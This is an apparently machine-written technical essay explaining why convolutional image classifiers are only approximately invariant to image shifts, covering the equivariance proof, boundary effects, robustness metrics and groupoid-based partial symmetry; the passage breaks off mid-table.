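# Why image classifiers fail when the subject is shifted or near the edge, and what this says about approximate symmetry

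## Why convolutional networks were expected to ignore position

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows by choosing one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "golf ball". The thing that the label names is the picture's subject. A dog is still a dog when it stands a little further to the left, and engineers wanted classifiers to respect this long before classifiers worked well. The convolutional neural network, which dominated the field for many years, seemed to guarantee it by design. According to *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023), its designers intended the output to stay the same when the picture moves, and the internal representation to move along with the picture. Real networks have both properties only roughly, and a shift of a single pixel sometimes changes the answer. The original expectation rests on a short and correct proof,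 but real networks do not fully meet the proof's assumptions.

### From a grid of numbers to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each storing a brightness as a number. A colour photograph has three such grids, called channels, for red, green and blue. Much of the research on position uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. ImageNet classifiers usually take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers across the three channels, and output one label.

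A neural network is made of layers, each of which turns an array of numbers into another array using adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. In a fully connected layer, the simplest kind, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, with a separate weight for each pixel. The weights that respond to a dog on the left are not tied to those that respond to a dog on the right, so training has to find both sets.

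A convolutional layer instead uses a small grid of weights called a filter, perhaps three by three. It places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map, and its large values mark the places where the image resembles the pattern in the filter, such as a vertical edge. A fixed function is then applied to each value separately, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, stress that only a few inputs contribute to each output and that the same weights are used at every location. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a three-by-three filter on one channel has nine weights, whatever the size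 of the image, while a single fully connected output over a 16-by-16 image needs 256.

Each output depends on one patch. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) defines an output's receptive field as the region of the input that can influence it. Stacking layers enlarges this region. With 3×3 filters and steps of one pixel, a value in the first layer depends on 3×3 pixels of the input, a value in the second on 5×5, and a value in the third on 7×7. Early layers can therefore respond only to small details, while later ones can respond to an ear or a whole head.

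Near the border, part of the filter extends past the edge of the image. If the layer skips those positions, its output map is smaller than its input, and the loss adds up over layers. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calculates that ten layers of five-by-five filters reduce a 240-by-240 image to 200 by 200, which removes about 30% of its area, all from the edges. The usual remedy is padding, which adds values around the image or feature map so that the filter fits at the border. Most networks pad with zeros. Circular padding instead copies values from the opposite side, as if the left and right edges of the picture touched.

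Networks also shrink their feature maps on purpose, to save computation and to widen receptive fields. A layer with a stride of two moves its filter two pixels at a time, which gives the same result as moving it one pixel at a time and discarding every other output. This is subsampling. Pooling layers often do it too: they slide a window over the map and keep the average or the largest value in each window. For an input of width i, a filter of width k, padding p on each side and stride s, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as

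o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. A row of six numbers and a filter of width three thus give four outputs without padding, six with one padded value at each end, and three if the stride is then two.

The last step turns the final feature maps into scores for the labels. Early networks put all the values from these maps into one list and fed it to fully connected layers. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, proposed global average pooling, which replaces each map with its mean over all positions. In their network the last layer has one map per category, so the mean of the "dog" map is the score for "dog". They mainly wanted to stop the network from memorising its training set. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 images in ten categories, the change cut the error from 11.59% to 10.41%. They also noted that averaging "sums out the spatial information"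 and so makes the network more robust to shifts.

### Invariance and equivariance

Two words carry most of the argument. Write T for a shift and f for a function that takes an image. The function is *invariant* if shifting the image leaves its output as it was:

f(T(x)) = f(x) for every image x and every allowed shift T.

It is *equivariant* if shifting the image shifts the output equally:

f(T(x)) = T(f(x)) for every image x and every allowed shift T.

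An invariant report, such as "there is a dog", stays the same when the dog moves, while an equivariant one, such as "there is a dog at column 40", should change to "column 42" when the dog moves two columns to the right. Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, treat invariance as the special case of equivariance in which the transformation does nothing to the output. A classifier's final answer should be invariant, but its early layers should not be, because recognising a face depends on the eyes being above the mouth, and a layer that discarded all positions would discard that arrangement too. Equivariant layers preserve the arrangement when the face shifts, and the last step can then drop the face's position.

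### Three ways to shift a row

"Shifting an image" is ambiguous, because something has to happen at the edges. As Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, puts it, "information is lost on one side" and the other side needs filling. A single row of six pixels is enough to show the options. Suppose the row is 4 0 1 3 0 2, and that the camera cut it out of a wider scene, 7 4 0 1 3 0 2 5. Moving the content one place to the right can mean any of these:

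| Kind of shift | Result | What fills the gap on the left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 0 1 3 0 2 | – |
| Cyclic | 2 4 0 1 3 0 | the 2 that left on the right |
| Zero-padded | 0 4 0 1 3 0 | a zero |
| Crop | 7 4 0 1 3 0 | the 7 next door in the scene |

The three results differ in one number out of six. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, they would differ in one column out of 224, which a viewer would struggle to notice. Mathematically, though, a cyclic shift only rearranges the numbers, while the other two discard the 2.

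Researchers use all three kinds of shift, for different purposes. Zhang tested CIFAR-10 networks with cyclic shifts and circular padding to rule out edge effects, so that any remaining sensitivity must come from other parts of the network. On ImageNet, Zhang used crop shifts, which are closer to how people train and test such networks. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, argue for crop shifts because they imitate a camera turning by a small angle, so that a little of the scene leaves the frame on one side and a little enters on the other. They resize each picture to 256 by 256 pixels, then crop it with a 224 by 224 window that they move. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, included a test that amounts to a zero-padded shift. They shrank each photograph, placed it on a black canvas and moved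 it by one pixel, so that only black left the frame.

A network can reach 100% agreement between an image and its shifted copies under cyclic shifts. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) notes that nothing guarantees such a score under crop shifts, because they change the content at the boundary.

### Fukushima's claim

The hope that a network could ignore position predates the term "convolutional network". In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, then at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, described the neocognitron, a layered network modelled loosely on the visual system of animals. Most character-reading machines of the time needed the character moved to a standard position first, and Fukushima's earlier network, the cognitron, treated the same pattern in two places as two different patterns. Fukushima designed the neocognitron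 to remove this limitation. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) wrote that the response of its last layer is "not affected by the pattern's position at all".

The design contains most of the parts described above. Its units form planes, and every unit in a plane applies the same weights to a different part of the input, as in a convolutional layer. A second kind of plane follows, in which each unit responds strongly whenever at least one unit in a small region of the preceding plane does. If the pattern moves slightly, a neighbouring unit in that region responds instead, so the later unit still responds. Pooling has the same purpose in later networks. After three repetitions of these two stages, each plane of the last layer has a single unit whose receptive field covers the whole input.

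Fukushima simulated the network on a 16-by-16 input, showing it the digits 0 to 4, 20 times each, without labels. He varied the position at random each time, which he noted made learning harder than a fixed position would have. After training, each digit activated only one unit in the last layer, wherever the digit appeared. A version with ten digits also worked, but only with careful tuning. This simulation with a few clean patterns on a very small grid was an achievement for 1980, but it does not show that the architecture must ignore position entirely for every image.

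### The proof

Azulay and Weiss give a two-line proof that the output of an idealised network is invariant to shifts. The proof assumes that every layer is convolutional with a stride of one and that the last step sums the responses over all positions.

In the six-number example, the row wraps round, so the last number's right-hand neighbour is the first. Layer 1 subtracts each number's right-hand neighbour from that number and replaces negative results with zero. Layer 2 adds each number's right-hand neighbour to that number. The last step sums the row.

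| Step | Original row | After a cyclic shift by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 0 1 3 0 2 | 2 4 0 1 3 0 |
| Layer 1 | 4 0 0 3 0 0 | 0 4 0 0 3 0 |
| Layer 2 | 4 0 3 3 0 4 | 4 4 0 3 3 0 |
| Sum | 14 | 14 |

The first three lines show equivariance, since the right-hand entry in each is the left-hand entry moved one place. The sums agree because they add the same six numbers in a different order.

Nothing depends on these particular filters. Number the positions 0 to N − 1, count them round in a circle, and write S for the shift by k places, so that (Sx)(n) = x(n − k). A convolutional layer L with weights w(u), a constant b and a fixed function σ computes

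(Lx)(n) = σ( b + Σᵤ w(u) · x(n + u) ).

Feed it the shifted row, and x(n + u) becomes x(n + u − k) throughout. The result is the old output read at position n − k:

(L(Sx))(n) = σ( b + Σᵤ w(u) · x(n − k + u) ) = (Lx)(n − k) = (S(Lx))(n).

The step works only because w and b do not depend on n. Since a shift passes through one layer unharmed, it passes through any number of them, and the whole stack F satisfies F(Sx) = S(F(x)). Let g be the final sum. Moving round the circle by k places visits every position exactly once, so g gives the same total for a row and for its shifted copy. Put together, in the one-line form that Michaeli and colleagues use:

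g(F(Sx)) = g(S(F(x))) = g(F(x)).

Both rows give the same total, so the later layers produce the same output for both. Global average pooling works equally well, because it only divides the sum by N. Real images need two indices and several channels, but the channels all shift together, so the same argument applies.

The result does not depend on training. As Azulay and Weiss point out, it holds for any pattern, including patterns unlike anything in the training set, and it would hold for a network with random weights. Zhang tested the result by comparing the feature maps of shifted and unshifted images inside VGG, a standard convolutional network, with wrap-round edges, and found perfect equivariance in every layer before the first subsampling step.

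Conversely, a linear layer that is equivariant to shifts must be a convolution, which helps explain why convolution became so standard. A fully connected linear layer from six numbers to six numbers has 36 weights. If it is equivariant to cyclic shifts, the weight from input m to output n must equal the weight from input m + 1 to output n + 1, and so on round the circle. That leaves only six free weights, which define a convolution with a filter six wide. Kondor and Trivedi proved more generally that, for a large class of transformations besides shifts, a layered network is equivariant if and only if each layer performs a suitably generalised convolution.

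### What the proof takes for granted

Every step of the argument used something about the network or the image, and it pays to write these premises down.

- **There is no border.** The calculation counted positions round in a circle. Kondor and Trivedi get the same effect by extending the image to an infinite plane, with zeros everywhere outside the photograph, so that a shifted subject never meets an edge. Michaeli and colleagues, who have to run their network on a real computer, restrict their guarantee to cyclic shifts and replace zero padding by circular padding.
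- **There is no subsampling.** Each layer must return one value for every position it receives. Otherwise "the same shift" of the output need not exist.
- **The final step ignores position.** A sum, a mean or a maximum over all positions does. A fully connected layer on the final maps, with its own weight for each position, in general does not.

Any of these can fail in a working classifier. One already failed in the neocognitron, whose planes shrink from 16 by 16 units to 10 by 10, then 8 by 8 and 6 by 6, because Fukushima let the density of units fall with depth. The invariance in that simulation was therefore an experimental finding that the theorem would not have predicted.

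Azulay and Weiss count random cropping during training as a second source of the expected invariance, separate from the architecture. Training programs usually cut a random window out of each photograph, so the same subject appears in many places. The examples might then supply whatever invariance the architecture lacks. This assumes that the cropped images really do show subjects everywhere in the frame. The proof doesn't need this assumption, because it holds for any weights. The assumption, which can also be false, becomes important once one of the three premises fails.

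### Two ways to score a classifier

Once exact invariance is in doubt, the question becomes how far a given classifier falls short, and two measures dominate the literature. Let f(I) be the label for image I, let I shifted by Δ be the same image after a shift Δ from some allowed set, and let 𝟙{…} equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Following Shifman and Weiss,

consistency = average over images I and shifts Δ of 𝟙{ f(I shifted by Δ) = f(I) },

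worst-case robustness = average over images I of the minimum over Δ of 𝟙{ f(I shifted by Δ) = f(I) }.

Consistency is the probability that a randomly chosen shift does not change the label. Worst-case robustness, which Shifman and Weiss call adversarial robustness, is the share of images whose label stays the same under every allowed shift. It cannot exceed consistency.

Consistency and worst-case robustness can differ widely. Suppose a classifier is tested on ten photographs under ten allowed shifts each, giving 100 pairs. If each photograph's label changes under exactly one shift, 90 pairs pass and consistency is 90%, but worst-case robustness is zero because every photograph has a shift that changes its label. If instead nine photographs keep their labels under every shift and the tenth changes under all ten, consistency is still 90%, but worst-case robustness is also 90%. Consistency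 alone therefore cannot distinguish failures spread across all the photographs from failures concentrated in a few.

The relevant measure depends on whether the shift is accidental or deliberate. Consistency is the relevant measure when a camera happens to point a little to one side. Michaeli and colleagues describe a person trying to fool a face scanner by moving around until it reports a match. The worst case matters there because the person needs only one position that fools the scanner.

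Real classifiers show this gap. Shifman and Weiss tested ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, with crop shifts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. At a shift size of one pixel, its consistency was 94.5% and its worst-case robustness 86.5%. At nine pixels, the figures were 91.6% and 69.8%. Part of this difference follows from the definitions. Allowing more shifts gives the adversary more to try, so worst-case robustness cannot rise, while consistency is an average and may hardly move. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) found the same pattern with larger shifts, roughly 10% of the image size, and rotations of up to 30 degrees. Standard classifiers coped reasonably with randomly chosen changes but did much worse when the experimenters searched a grid for the most damaging one.

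Neither measure depends on whether the label is right, so a program that answers "dog" to every photograph scores 100% on both. Some papers therefore report a stricter figure, worst-case accuracy, which is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed shift. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested XCiT-Nano, a small network that mixes convolution with other operations. It labelled 70.4% of unshifted ImageNet photographs correctly and had a consistency of 83.7% under random cyclic shifts. It labelled only 50.9% of the photographs correctly under every one of the 169 cyclic shifts of up to six pixels in each direction.

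Figures from different papers may not be directly comparable, because the definitions vary. Zhang measures consistency by comparing two randomly shifted copies of an image, while Shifman and Weiss compare the original with one shifted copy. The output being compared can also differ. Besides the label, Shifman and Weiss examined the list of numbers from which the network derives it. They used these numbers to find the most similar other photograph of the same category, then checked whether the shift changed which photograph that was. For ResNet50 and one-pixel shifts, the photograph stayed the same 76% of the time, and the label 94.5% of the time.

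## Why shifting a photograph cannot be an exact symmetry

The proof of invariance used cyclic shifts, but moving a camera cuts part of the scene out of the frame and brings in content that the original photograph never recorded. No classifier, whatever its network, can give the same label after every such shift and still name subjects correctly.

### What a symmetry has to satisfy

Mathematicians describe symmetry with groups. A group is a collection of transformations in which any two, carried out one after the other, give a third. One member does nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. A group G *acts* on a set of images if each g in G turns every image x in the set into another image g·x in the set, and if two rules hold. In the notation of Ibort, Jiménez-Vázquez and Pérez-Pardo (2026), in *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks*, they are

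e·x = x and (gh)·x = g·(h·x),

where e is the transformation that does nothing and gh means "first h, then g". Together the rules imply that g⁻¹·(g·x) = x, so going there and back restores the image exactly.

Mirror reflection passes this test, since flipping a photograph twice returns the original. Cyclic shifts pass too. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) treats them as a finite group whose members only permute the pixels. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 cyclic shifts, one for each position to which its top left pixel can move. Kondor and Trivedi use an infinite grid, whose shifts also form a group that acts exactly.

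Zero-padded shifts are not exact symmetries because none of them, apart from the shift by zero, has an inverse. Shifting the earlier row 4 0 1 3 0 2 one step to the right gives 0 4 0 1 3 0, and shifting it back gives 4 0 1 3 0 0, without the final 2. In the same way, moving a photograph right by d pixels and back left by d pixels leaves its last d columns black. Two zero-padded shifts in the same direction do still combine into a single shift by the total distance.

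A more basic problem with crop shifts is that a photograph alone doesn't determine its shifted version. In the earlier example, the number just outside the crop was 7, but the same six numbers could have come from a scene with a 9 there. The shift acts on the scene, but the classifier receives only the cropped part. *Long Scale Error Control in Low Light Image and Video Enhancement* (2022), a paper about brightening dark pictures, concludes that the theory of group actions therefore does not strictly apply. Padding doesn't solve this, because it makes the calculation near the border differ from the one near the centre. The paper still calls it unwise to ignore equivariance just because the theory is inexact here, since in many tasks the right answer at a pixel should not depend on the pixel's position.

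Theorists usually recover an exact action by replacing the photograph's finite grid with a different one. *Symmetry-Based Structured Matrices for Efficient Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2024) uses the infinite grid, with zeros outside the photograph. Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, add a margin of padding and join the opposite sides. With a three-by-three filter, a 224-by-224 image becomes a wrapped grid of 226 by 226. Both methods are legitimate, but the resulting theorems apply to photographs that have an endless black background or wrap around at the edges, which cameras don't produce.

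### The size of the boundary error

How much this matters depends on the size of the shift. If a square image n pixels wide moves a pixels sideways and b pixels vertically, the share of its content that is new equals

1 − (1 − a/n)(1 − b/n).

For n = 224 this gives:

| Shift | Pixels replaced | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel sideways | 224 | 0.45% |
| 9 pixels sideways | 2,016 | 4.0% |
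| 56 pixels sideways | 12,544 | 25% |
| 56 pixels in both directions | 21,952 | 44% |

A one-pixel shift preserves almost all of a photograph's content, but a diagonal shift by a quarter of its width and height replaces nearly half of it, so a different answer from the classifier may then be correct.

It helps to separate the part of a shift that is an exact symmetry from the part that is not. Write C for the cyclic shift by d pixels and Z for the zero-padded shift by the same amount. Then

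Z(x) = C(x) + E,

where E, the boundary error, is zero everywhere except in the uncovered strip. In the row of six, 0 4 0 1 3 0 equals 2 4 0 1 3 0 plus an error of −2 in the first place. A crop shift splits up in the same way. Its result, 7 4 0 1 3 0, differs from the cyclic one by +5 in the first place.

If only black pixels leave the frame, E is zero and the zero-padded shift is the same as the cyclic one. This was true of Azulay and Weiss's black-canvas test, so lost content cannot explain any label changes there.

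The split also shows what exact cyclic invariance would buy. Suppose that a function f has it, so that f(C(x)) = f(x). Then

f(Z(x)) − f(x) = f(C(x) + E) − f(C(x)),

and the boundary error accounts for the whole change. If f never changes by more than L times the change in its input, the output moves by at most L‖E‖, where ‖E‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Nothing guarantees a small L in a trained network, though.

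Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs*, prove a bound on how much a shift can change the power spectrum of an attention map. An attention map is a grid that records how strongly a model for text and images weights each part of a picture. Its power spectrum records how much coarse and fine variation the grid contains, but not where that variation lies. They write a shifted map as a cyclic shift of the original plus an error that includes boundary effects. The cyclic shift leaves the normalised spectrum unchanged. If the size of the error relative to the map is ρ, and ρ is at most 1, the error changes the normalised spectrum by at most 2ρ in total across all frequencies.

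For a uniformly grey photograph under a zero-padded shift of d pixels, ρ is √(d/224), which is 0.067 for one pixel and 0.5 for 56. Two normalised spectra can differ by at most 2, so the bound is tight for one pixel (0.13) and loose for 56 (1.0). A power spectrum discards too much of a picture's arrangement to replace a classifier, but the example shows that a summary with exact cyclic invariance can also be stable when a shift alters the border.

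### From a cat to no cat, one pixel at a time

Smaller shifts cause smaller boundary errors, but small shifts add up to large ones, and this rules out exact invariance even for small shifts.

Imagine a wide scene with a cat on the left and a bare wall to the right of it. The cat is 100 pixels wide. A crop window 224 pixels wide starts with the whole cat in view, touching the window's left edge, and then moves to the right one pixel at a time. Call the successive crops x₀, x₁, and so on up to x₁₀₀, in which the cat has just disappeared. Now suppose the following:

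1. Each crop is a one-pixel crop shift of the one before it.
2. The classifier f is exactly invariant to one-pixel crop shifts, so f(xᵢ₊₁) = f(xᵢ) at every step.
3. The classifier is useful: it labels x₀ "cat" and gives x₁₀₀ some other label.

Premises 1 and 2 give f(x₀) = f(x₁) = … = f(x₁₀₀), which contradicts premise 3. Premise 1 is a geometric fact, and a useful classifier has to satisfy premise 3, so it must violate premise 2, which means that at least one single-pixel shift changes the label.

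The same argument applies to any two photographs of the same size. If they are placed side by side, the crop window can slide from one to the other in 224 one-pixel steps. A function that is exactly invariant to one-pixel crop shifts on every possible image must therefore give both photographs the same output. Since the two photographs were arbitrary, the function is constant. Someone could object that the crops in between contain a seam that no camera would record, so a classifier need not behave sensibly on them. This objection doesn't apply to the example of the cat and the wall, which belong to a single real scene. With zero-padded shifts, every photograph is black after 224 steps to the right, so an exactly invariant classifier would have to give every photograph the label of a black square.

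The argument shows only that the output must change at least once along the chain, so 99 of the 100 neighbouring pairs could still agree. The change need not happen while the entire cat is in view. The argument does little to explain the one-pixel failures that Shifman and Weiss measured in ResNet50, because losing one column out of 224 seldom removes the subject.

A classifier usually computes a probability for each category before choosing a label, and these probabilities show more detail than the label alone. Suppose that the cat's probability falls from 0.95 in x₀ to 0.05 in x₁₀₀. The average fall over the 100 steps is 0.009, so at least one step must lower the probability by 0.009 or more. In one classifier, the probability might fall evenly. In another, it might stay at 0.95 for 60 steps and then drop to 0.05 in a single step. Both are consistent with the argument, but most people would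 prefer the classifier whose probability falls evenly.

Even when the cat's probability falls evenly, the label flips at a single pixel. If "wall" is the only alternative, the two categories tie at step 50, and at step 51 the cat's probability drops from 0.500 to 0.491 and the label changes to "wall". A changed label is therefore weak evidence of erratic behaviour unless we also know how far the probabilities moved. The output has to change somewhere, so a classifier should be judged by where it changes and how abruptly.

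### Two ways of breaking the chain

Cyclic shifts avoid the contradiction. A cat that leaves on the left re-enters on the right, and after 224 steps the original photograph returns. Every image in the sequence contains all of the cat's pixels, so a network can be exactly invariant and still label every image correctly. But the guarantee covers only cyclic shifts, which photographers never make. Some of these shifts also split the cat, leaving its head at one edge of the frame and its hindquarters at the other, and an exactly invariant network has to treat the split cat just as it treats the whole one.

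The other remedy is to ask for invariance only while the subject stays in view. A cat 100 pixels wide fits into a 224-pixel frame at 125 horizontal positions, and "cat" is the right label at all of them. A classifier can be invariant across those positions without contradiction, and this is close to what most people mean when they say a classifier should ignore position.

If a shift must keep the whole subject in the frame, the allowed shifts depend on the photograph. A cat in the middle can move 62 pixels either way, while a cat at the left edge can move 124 pixels to the right and none to the left. Allowed shifts also can't always be combined. A cat in the middle can move 40 pixels to the right, but repeating that move pushes part of it out of the frame.

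There is also no natural place to draw the limit. If half the cat, or 50 columns, is visible, almost anyone would still say "cat" when those columns show the head, but some would hesitate when they show hindquarters and a tail. Under a strict rule, such as "at least 50 columns must be visible", a one-pixel shift from 50 columns to 49 would again make the difference. This is the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. A classifier can handle the vagueness by gradually lowering its probability as the evidence leaves the frame, but an exact definition of invariance doesn't allow such a decline.

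### Approximate and partial invariance

Two weaker definitions do have room. Wang, Walters and Yu (2022), in *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics*, developed theirs for networks that forecast the motion of fluids. Their introductory example is heat spreading through a metal plate. The heat equation has perfect rotational symmetry, but a real plate varies slightly in thickness or composition, so the heat spreads with only approximate symmetry. They call a function f ε-approximately equivariant under a group G if

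‖f(g·x) − g·f(x)‖ ≤ ε for every g in G,

at every input x. On the right-hand side, g acts on the output. For invariance the condition becomes ‖f(g·x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε. The smallest ε that works for all inputs and all transformations is the function's equivariance error, and an error of zero brings back the exact definition.

The definition assumes that the group acts on the inputs, so for crop shifts x must be a scene together with a window position. The value of ε also depends on the set of shifts it covers. If a classifier's output falls evenly along the cat's chain, it satisfies the condition with ε = 0.009 when the set contains only one-pixel shifts. When the set contains all shifts up to 100 pixels, ε must be at least 0.90. A bound that grows with distance, such as 0.009 per pixel, describes this classifier better than any single number.

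A tolerance ε is harder to apply to labels, because two labels either agree or differ. If a difference counts as 1, any ε below 1 requires exact invariance. Measures of labels, such as consistency, therefore count how often the labels change.

Wang and colleagues also prove that if the function to be learned has equivariance error δ, a strictly equivariant model must be wrong by at least δ/2 on some input. They assume transformations that preserve the size of a vector, as rotations do. To see why this holds for invariance, suppose the right output is 0.95 for one view and 0.05 for another. A strictly invariant model has to give both views the same output, so the best it can do is 0.50, which is wrong by 0.45 each time.

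Petrache and Trivedi vary the set of transformations instead. Starting from a set G, they define the ε-stabiliser of a function as

Stab_ε(f) = { g in G : ee(f, g) ≤ ε },

where ee(f, g) is the largest change that the transformation g makes to f over all inputs. In words, the stabiliser collects the transformations under which f is nearly unchanged. If it contains all of G for some small ε, the symmetry is approximate. If it contains only some members of G, the symmetry is partial. Their f is strictly the model's loss, a number that measures how far its output lies from the correct one, so that the labels enter the definition as well.

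When ε is above zero, the stabiliser is usually not a group, because errors add up. Take the classifier that loses 0.009 per pixel and set ε = 0.05. It loses 0.045 under a five-pixel shift, so that shift belongs to the stabiliser, but it loses 0.09 under two such shifts in a row, so their combination does not. When ε = 0, there are no errors to add up, and Petrache and Trivedi note that the stabiliser is then automatically a group.

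One of Petrache and Trivedi's own examples of partial symmetry does not fit this definition. For handwritten digits, they allow rotations of up to 60 degrees either way, a third of all rotations, and set ε to zero. These rotations are not a group, since two turns of 50 degrees make 100, so they cannot be the zero-error stabiliser of a function on all images. The example makes sense only for digits that start upright. Petrache and Trivedi point out that a digit already turned by 20 degrees and then turned by another 50 ends up at 70, outside the range of the data. They leave sets of transformations that depend on the input to future work.

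For photographs, the set of allowed shifts has to depend on the image. Let A(x) be the set of shifts that keep the subject of x sufficiently in view. Partial invariance then means that ‖f(g·x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε for every g in A(x), with no condition on the other shifts. Whether half a cat is sufficiently in view is still a judgment, but an experimenter can state that judgment by specifying A(x).

### Labels, photographs and classifiers

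The word "symmetry" can also cause confusion because it can refer to a property of the correct labels, of the photographs that people take, or of the classifier. Any one of these can be symmetric without the others.

| Symmetry of | Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The labels | The right label for g·x is the right label for x | The shift moves the cat out of the frame |
| The data distribution | g·x is as likely to turn up as x | Photographers put their subjects near the middle |
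| The model | f(g·x) = f(x) | A one-pixel shift turns "cat" into another label |

Moving a cat to the corner of a photograph does not change its label, but people rarely photograph cats there. The labels are therefore symmetric under shifts, while the data distribution is not. A classifier trained on such photographs has seen few cats in corners and may handle them badly, but its average score will barely drop if the test photographs come from the same source. The reverse can happen with scanned digits. If a scanner receives pages upside down as often as upright, the data distribution is symmetric under half-turns, but the labels are not, because a half-turn makes a 6 into a 9.

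If the labels are symmetric, a model's lack of symmetry is a flaw in the model. But a model that is more symmetric than the labels has the unavoidable error that Wang and colleagues calculated. Petrache and Trivedi base their theory on this comparison between the model's symmetry and that of the labels, and derive conditions under which the best model has some equivariance error.

They also point out a failure of symmetry in the data that does not come from photographers' habits. In segmentation, where a model has to label every pixel, the correct output should shift with the input. It cannot do so completely on a finite image of any size, because positions near the border move outside the frame.

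Petrache and Trivedi note that applying a randomly chosen member of the group to each training example makes the data distribution symmetric, whatever it was before. This is easy for cyclic shifts, but crop shifts need a larger scene to supply the new content. If a crop shift moves the cat out of the frame and leaves only a bare wall, "cat" is still the wrong label, even when the shifts are randomised.

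### What survives inside the frame

Restricting the shifts still leaves the border itself unexplained. A more recent approach keeps every shift and restricts the pixels to which it applies. If the frame is D, a shift g moves some pixels of D to places inside D and the rest out of sight. Ibort and colleagues keep the first kind and treat g as a partial transformation,

g : D ∩ g⁻¹D → D ∩ gD,

from the pixels that stay in the frame to the places where they land. A one-pixel shift to the right of a row of six moves the first five pixels and leaves the last one without a destination. On those five pixels the shift has an exact inverse. What zero padding destroyed is simply outside the claim.

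Partial transformations of this sort fit into a groupoid, though they don't form a group. A groupoid consists of arrows between points. Every arrow has an inverse, and two arrows combine only if one begins where the other ends. Alan Weinstein's *Groupoids* (1996) illustrates this with a tiled bathroom floor. An infinite tiling has infinitely many symmetries, since sliding it by a whole tile changes nothing. Restricting it to a rectangular room leaves only four symmetries, although the pattern still visibly repeats. The groupoid captures this repetition because it keeps the arrows from each tile to the others.

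Unlike a tiled floor, a photograph has a border that affects the calculation. Ibort and colleagues therefore keep only motions that match the local shape of the frame, taking interior points to interior points, edges to edges and corners to corners. On a 224-by-224 grid this gives 49,284 interior pixels, 888 edge pixels and 4 corners. Their layers replace the usual padding rule with separate weights for each kind of pixel and further weights that connect the three kinds. All four edges count as one kind because the allowed motions include rotations and reflections as well as shifts.

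A single layer can be exactly equivariant for every partial motion that survives. This requires a form of weight sharing in which the weight connecting two pixels stays the same when a motion carries both of them to new places inside the frame. Stacking such layers does not preserve equivariance, so the step that made the original proof so short fails here. Ibort and colleagues show why with a five-pixel example.

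Their layer replaces each pixel by the sum of its two neighbours, with nothing beyond the ends. Apply it twice to a row with a single 1 at the left end, and then to the same row after a shift by one place to the right:

| Stage | Original row | Shifted row | What equivariance predicts for the shifted row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 |
| After one layer | 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 | ? 0 1 0 0 |
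| After two layers | 1 0 1 0 0 | 0 2 0 1 0 | ? 1 0 1 0 |

The question mark stands for the first place. The shift moves nothing there, so equivariance does not determine its value. After one layer the other four places are correct, but the first place holds a 1 with no counterpart in the original row, because the counterpart would lie beyond the left end. The second layer carries this 1 into the second place, which becomes 2 instead of 1. Ibort and colleagues recover exact equivariance for two pixels by dropping one pixel at each end of the partial shift.

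With more layers, the loss spreads inwards. If each layer reaches r pixels to either side (r = 1 for a three-by-three filter), the margin to discard after n layers is ⌊n/2⌋·r pixels when there are no nonlinear functions between them, and (n − 1)·r when there are functions such as ReLU. The larger margin is sometimes necessary. In a trained network with four nonlinear layers and r = 2, the mismatch under a partial quarter-turn was 0.11 with a margin of four pixels and 0.096 with a margin of five. With a margin of six, the value given by (n − 1)·r, it fell to about 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. Motions that map the whole frame onto itself, such as a mirror reflection, need no margin at any depth.

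These margins are substantial for a deep network. A one-pixel shift of a 224-pixel-wide image leaves 223 columns in common. If the input is blank outside those columns, fifty nonlinear layers of three-by-three filters at full resolution require a margin of 49 pixels on each side, which leaves 125 columns with guaranteed equivariance. With the rest of the photograph in place, the margin grows to 50 pixels, the full reach of the stack, and 123 columns remain. These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual error in the outer columns may be small.

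The groupoid theory also explains how the label can change even when the feature maps are exactly right. Equivariance in the interior concerns only content that both crops share, but the final average runs over the whole map, including the strip that has just come into view and the margin that the border has affected. Ibort and colleagues therefore exclude global pooling from their guarantee for partial motions. They also exclude subsampling, because it changes the grid on which the arrows are defined, and their own implementation keeps the grid fixed. Ordinary image classifiers use both global pooling and subsampling, so the guarantee does not cover them as a whole.

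## How borders and final layers reveal position to a network

A convolutional filter receives the values in the patch it covers, but not the patch's coordinates. Trained networks still contain usable information about where things are in the image. Much of it comes from padding, which engineers added mainly to stop feature maps from shrinking. The last few layers also provide position information if they have separate weights for each location.

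### How a border effect reaches the centre

Take a filter with three weights, all equal to 1, so that each output is the sum of a number and its two neighbours. Apply it repeatedly to a row of seven 1s, a one-dimensional grey wall, with a zero as padding at each end:

| Stage | Row with zero padding | Every value on an endless wall |
|---|---|---|
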